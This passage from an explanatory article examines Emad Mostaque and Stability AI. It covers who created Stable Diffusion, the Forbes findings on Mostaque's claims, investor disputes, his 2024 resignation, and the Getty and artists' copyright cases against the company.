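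He still argues for open models, but with a different emphasis. In The Singju Post's *The Last Economy* (2025), he said that AI models were "lying more and more" and that everyone should have the right to an open one that works in their interest. In the July interview he complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had the most advanced AI almost to themselves, and recalled losing access to Anthropic's Fable model for 18 days at the US government's behest. His company is building open systems for schools, health care and government, which he described to Yampolskiy as "narrow tools". He hopes they will counterbalance the big companies' AI but does not expect them to remove the danger. When Shapira asked him to imagine that everyone supported his plan, he said it was hard to see the chance of catastrophe falling below 30 or 40 per cent.

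## What reporters and courts found about Stability AI

TIME's editors did not say which of Mostaque's claims they thought were exaggerated. Much of Stability AI's value depended on its connection with Stable Diffusion. A judge in London has since reviewed the emails and chat messages Mostaque sent in the months before the model's release.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The design came from CompVis, a university research group based in Munich and Heidelberg. Its members included Professor Björn Ommer and Robin Rombach, and Patrick Esser of Runway worked with them. In December 2021 they published a paper on a way to generate pictures with less computing power. Earlier diffusion models removed noise from the full grid of pixels, whereas theirs worked on a compressed version of the picture. CompVis put its code and weights online the next day. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty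 Images v Stability AI* (2025), both sides agreed that Stability had no responsibility for this early model. Stability's technical expert said that the paper and code supplied the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion.

Stability contributed computing power when Mostaque agreed to give Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster of machines that Amazon had made available to the company. On his university's website in September 2022, Ommer credited the extra power and training examples with making the model "one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms". The weights appeared on CompVis's pages around 22 August 2022. Stability announced the release on its site the same day and recommended DreamStudio, its commercial service for using the model.

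On this evidence, Stability's later description, "co-released", is fair. Mostaque was less careful in private that summer. On 21 June he asked an investment firm to support "our cutting edge open image model", and a week later he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". Rombach did not become a Stability employee until the autumn, after the release.

On 8 August, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat that the academic model and Stability's service would both be known as Stable Diffusion. If someone used the open model to make "horrible things" that the service would have filtered out, he said, the public would not know the difference. He wondered about giving the research model another name, but it was released as Stable Diffusion. The shared name probably also encouraged people to credit Stability for the researchers'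 work.

Getty Images used these messages to argue that Stability was legally responsible for the first version. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, found that they showed only involvement or assistance in developing it, which was not enough to make the company directly liable. She did not have to decide how much credit each party deserved. Stability's defence was still hard to reconcile with Mostaque's emails, because he had called it "our" model when he was looking for money, while three years later the company's lawyers stressed that CompVis had released it on pages that CompVis controlled.

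There is much less doubt about version 2.0. Stability trained it from scratch on a new dataset, Rombach worked on it as an employee, and the licence names Stability as a copyright owner.

### The Forbes investigation and Mostaque's replies

Forbes interviewed more than 30 people for its investigation, which it published on 4 June 2023, seventeen days before TIME's company entry. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) set out the main findings and the rebuttal Mostaque posted.

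Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability had not heard of the project when his group created it. "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he said. Forbes also reported that Mostaque had issued press releases that left out how the program began. Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator with the Munich group and Runway. Both could be right, since Ommer was talking about the invention and Mostaque about the first release. But sharing credit later does not excuse leaving the researchers out of earlier statements.

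Mostaque had said that he held bachelor's and master's degrees from Oxford. Forbes found that he had no master's degree and was applying for the "Oxford MA", which the university grants to its graduates without further study. He replied that he technically had neither degree because he had missed his graduation ceremony, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post. His reply largely concedes the point, but it is a minor one, and nobody suggested that he had not studied at Oxford.

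The dispute over Amazon mattered more, because computing power was Stability's main contribution to the first model. According to Forbes, Mostaque had claimed an 80 per cent discount from Amazon's cloud business, but a Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees said Amazon had threatened to cut the company off over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque replied that Amazon had built Stability a rare dedicated cluster under a "strategic business alliance", and that some "payment timing issues" had been resolved by August 2022. The court case later confirmed that the cluster existed. Mostaque's reply did not show that Stability had received the discount, and in it he admitted that the company had paid late.

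Forbes also reported that Mostaque had listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. Three of them had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of a Covid-19 data project from the company's early days. This is some of the strongest evidence in the investigation, since it comes from the supposed partners, and PetaPixel found no answer to it in Mostaque's rebuttal.

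Mostaque's pitch decks also credited Stability with having "co-created" Midjourney, a rival image generator. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had only made a very small donation. Mostaque replied that the two companies had discussed creating products together, and that his decks had always listed Midjourney as independent.

These findings justify TIME's use of "reportedly", at least on the degree, the partnerships and Midjourney. They don't show whether Stability's App Store figure was wrong, but they explain why an editor would have attributed it to the company.

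### Investors lose confidence

Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) give the fullest account of the investor dispute in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*. The two Fortune reporters interviewed 20 people and read hundreds of pages of documents. Most of their sources were anonymous.

The investment firm Coatue first emailed Mostaque about ten days after Stable Diffusion's initial launch in August 2022. By 19 September, Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and others had invested $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Investors still had more than a month to check the business, and they reviewed its revenue, talked to customers and read the Amazon contract. A former employee said Stability cleared its backlog with Amazon only after Coatue and Lightspeed got involved, slightly later than the August date Mostaque gave.

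Coatue's doubts began well before the Forbes article. By the end of January 2023, its board representative, Sri Viswanath, had told the company it should hire a new chief executive, according to one unnamed person. Former employees described a business without structure or a clear way to make money. Mostaque told Fortune that a fixed strategy would have been "weird" for a young technology company, and admitted to "some poor choices in leaders". Stability also tried to raise more money, reportedly at the $4 billion valuation, but investors would not agree. Mostaque denied there had been formal discussions about a valuation.

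In July 2023 Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of Stability AI, sued Mostaque and the company. Hodes alleged that Mostaque had persuaded him that the business was essentially worthless and had bought his 15 per cent stake for $100, in sales in October 2021 and May 2022. *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Stability called the suit "without merit". The headline's $500 million depends on a $4 billion valuation that the company never obtained. At a $1 billion valuation, 15 per cent would have been worth $150 million, or less if new investors had diluted it.

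Hodes also alleged that Mostaque had been working on Stable Diffusion while calling the stake worthless. This is more plausible for the second sale than for the first, because messages in the Getty case show Mostaque talking with Rombach's team by June 2022, but in October 2021 the researchers had not yet published their paper. Neither point proves that Mostaque deceived anyone. Metz and Bergen reported no ruling on the suit when he resigned, eight months after Hodes filed it.

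DailyAI's *Stability AI under pressure as senior staff leave* reported that at least six top executives had left by that summer, including the chief operating officer. "Of course there's churn," Mostaque said, blaming a poor cultural fit. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the company's audio work, said publicly that he left because he objected to its approach to copyright.

The break with the investors came in October. Coatue gave up its board seat on October 5. One source attributed this to a conflict of interest, because Intel was investing in Stability and Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. On October 24, Coatue wrote to the company's leaders, calling for Mostaque to step down and for talks on a sale. It also asked how much Stability had paid Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi, who was a former executive, and two other executives. Mostaque said the board had always approved such payments.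 Lightspeed, which had also left the boardroom, had separately told Stability that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. Mathews and Garfinkle independently confirmed Coatue's letter and saw documents recording Lightspeed's complaint, so these are among the better supported parts of their account.

*Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reported in November, citing anonymous sources, that the company had approached the AI firms Cohere and Jasper about a sale. Stability replied that several parties were interested but that it was not trying to sell.

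Two unnamed people also told them that Stability was spending about $8 million a month when Intel invested. Mostaque wrote, in a post he later deleted, that revenue had been $1.2 million in August and was on course for $3 million in November. If both sets of figures are right, the company was still losing about $5 million a month after more than doubling its revenue. Intel had put in just under $50 million, enough to cover losses at that rate for about ten months.

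### Two accounts of the resignation

Stability announced on 22 March 2024 that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board. The chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, took over as interim heads.

Mostaque said the decision to resign was his own and that he wanted to work on the concentration of power in AI. He told Fortune that he planned a project in "decentralized AI", with models for particular countries, sciences and industries, and said there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business". Bloomberg's reporters attributed the resignation to quarrels with investors and the loss of senior staff. When they texted him for comment, he joked that he had "returned to being a secret agent". Several people had told Bloomberg the year before that he claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government.

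The two accounts of Mostaque's departure are fairly easy to reconcile. Mostaque said he controlled a majority of the votes and nobody had a mechanism to remove him, which fits Coatue's failure to unseat him in October. But he could not use those votes to make anyone invest, and the leaked letter made it harder for the company to progress. He may well have chosen to leave because he had few attractive reasons to stay. His stated plan was also more than an excuse, since he went on to build open systems at Intelligent Internet.

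Mostaque also had defenders. Joseph Jacks, an investor in Stability, told Fortune that he was a visionary with "shitty investors who tried to kick him out of his own company".

Stability AI continued to operate after Mostaque left. By November 2025 its board included the film director James Cameron, according to Not Ltd's *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*.

### The copyright cases

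Getty sued Stability in London in January 2023, alleging mainly that the company had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted using at least some of them but said the training took place outside the United Kingdom. At the trial in June 2025, Getty had no evidence to the contrary and abandoned the claim, so the court never decided whether training a model this way is lawful. Getty also dropped its claim over the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue.

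The remaining argument was narrower and concerned the model's weights. British law restricts importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article and that downloading the model in Britain amounted to importing it. But it conceded that the weights do not store copies of its photographs. The judge rejected the claim on 4 November 2025 (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

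The judge did find that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, because early versions of the model sometimes put an imitation of Getty's watermark on pictures. According to PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright*, she held Stability responsible only for models it had offered through its own platforms, not for the CompVis release. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* quotes her describing these findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

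The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a set of rulings from 16 December, allowed Getty to appeal on the argument about weights because no court had considered the question before and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal that week.

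American courts may reach the question that the London trial did not. Getty first sued in Delaware, alleging that Stability copied 12 million images. It filed a new complaint in California in August 2025 because Stability accepted jurisdiction there, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that Judge Trina Thompson let most of the case go ahead in April 2026. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a legal claim.

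The artists' class action has moved more slowly. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it in October 2023, according to Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action*. In August 2024 he let two theories against Stability proceed: that the model is itself an infringing copy of the artists' work, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing that work. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, noted that both depend on whether the works exist inside the model in some form, a point Getty had given up in London.

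The parties have also changed. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in January, lists eight artists as plaintiffs. Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz remain, but Kelly McKernan, whom TIME profiled, is no longer listed. Runway is now a defendant alongside Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt. The judge has moved the hearing that could decide the case without a trial to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026). Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a newer suit from a car photography company, Evox Productions.

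These cases could matter more to developers of open models than to their closed rivals. A ruling against training would affect both alike, because both copy pictures when they train a model. But if a court accepts that giving someone the weights means giving them a copy of the artists' work, every download of an open model could count against its developer. Getty's argument in London likewise applied to people who downloaded Stable Diffusion, but not to those who used it through DreamStudio, where the weights stayed on Stability's machines.

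### Whether openness was to blame

Giving the model away made Stability's business harder. One former employee told Fortune that for a long time the company was "just giving these models away for free" while it looked for revenue elsewhere. The company seems to have recognized the problem, because in November 2023 it released Stable Diffusion 1.6 through its paid platform instead of publishing the weights.

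But openness does not explain the disputed partnerships, the late bills or the quarrel over executives' pay. Stability also had to buy a lot of computing power without the multibillion-dollar backing that OpenAI had from Microsoft and Anthropic had from Amazon and Google. A closed company with the same costs and management could also have run out of money, and an open company with better management or a richer parent company might have avoided it.

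Stability's financial trouble is also weak evidence about whether releasing weights is good for the public. A company can lose money on a model that helps millions of people or profit from one that does serious harm. By December 2025 Stability had retired every version of the model at issue in the London case, but downloaded copies still worked. This openness benefited anyone who had built a product on one of those versions, but it also meant that people could go on misusing a model its original developer no longer maintained.
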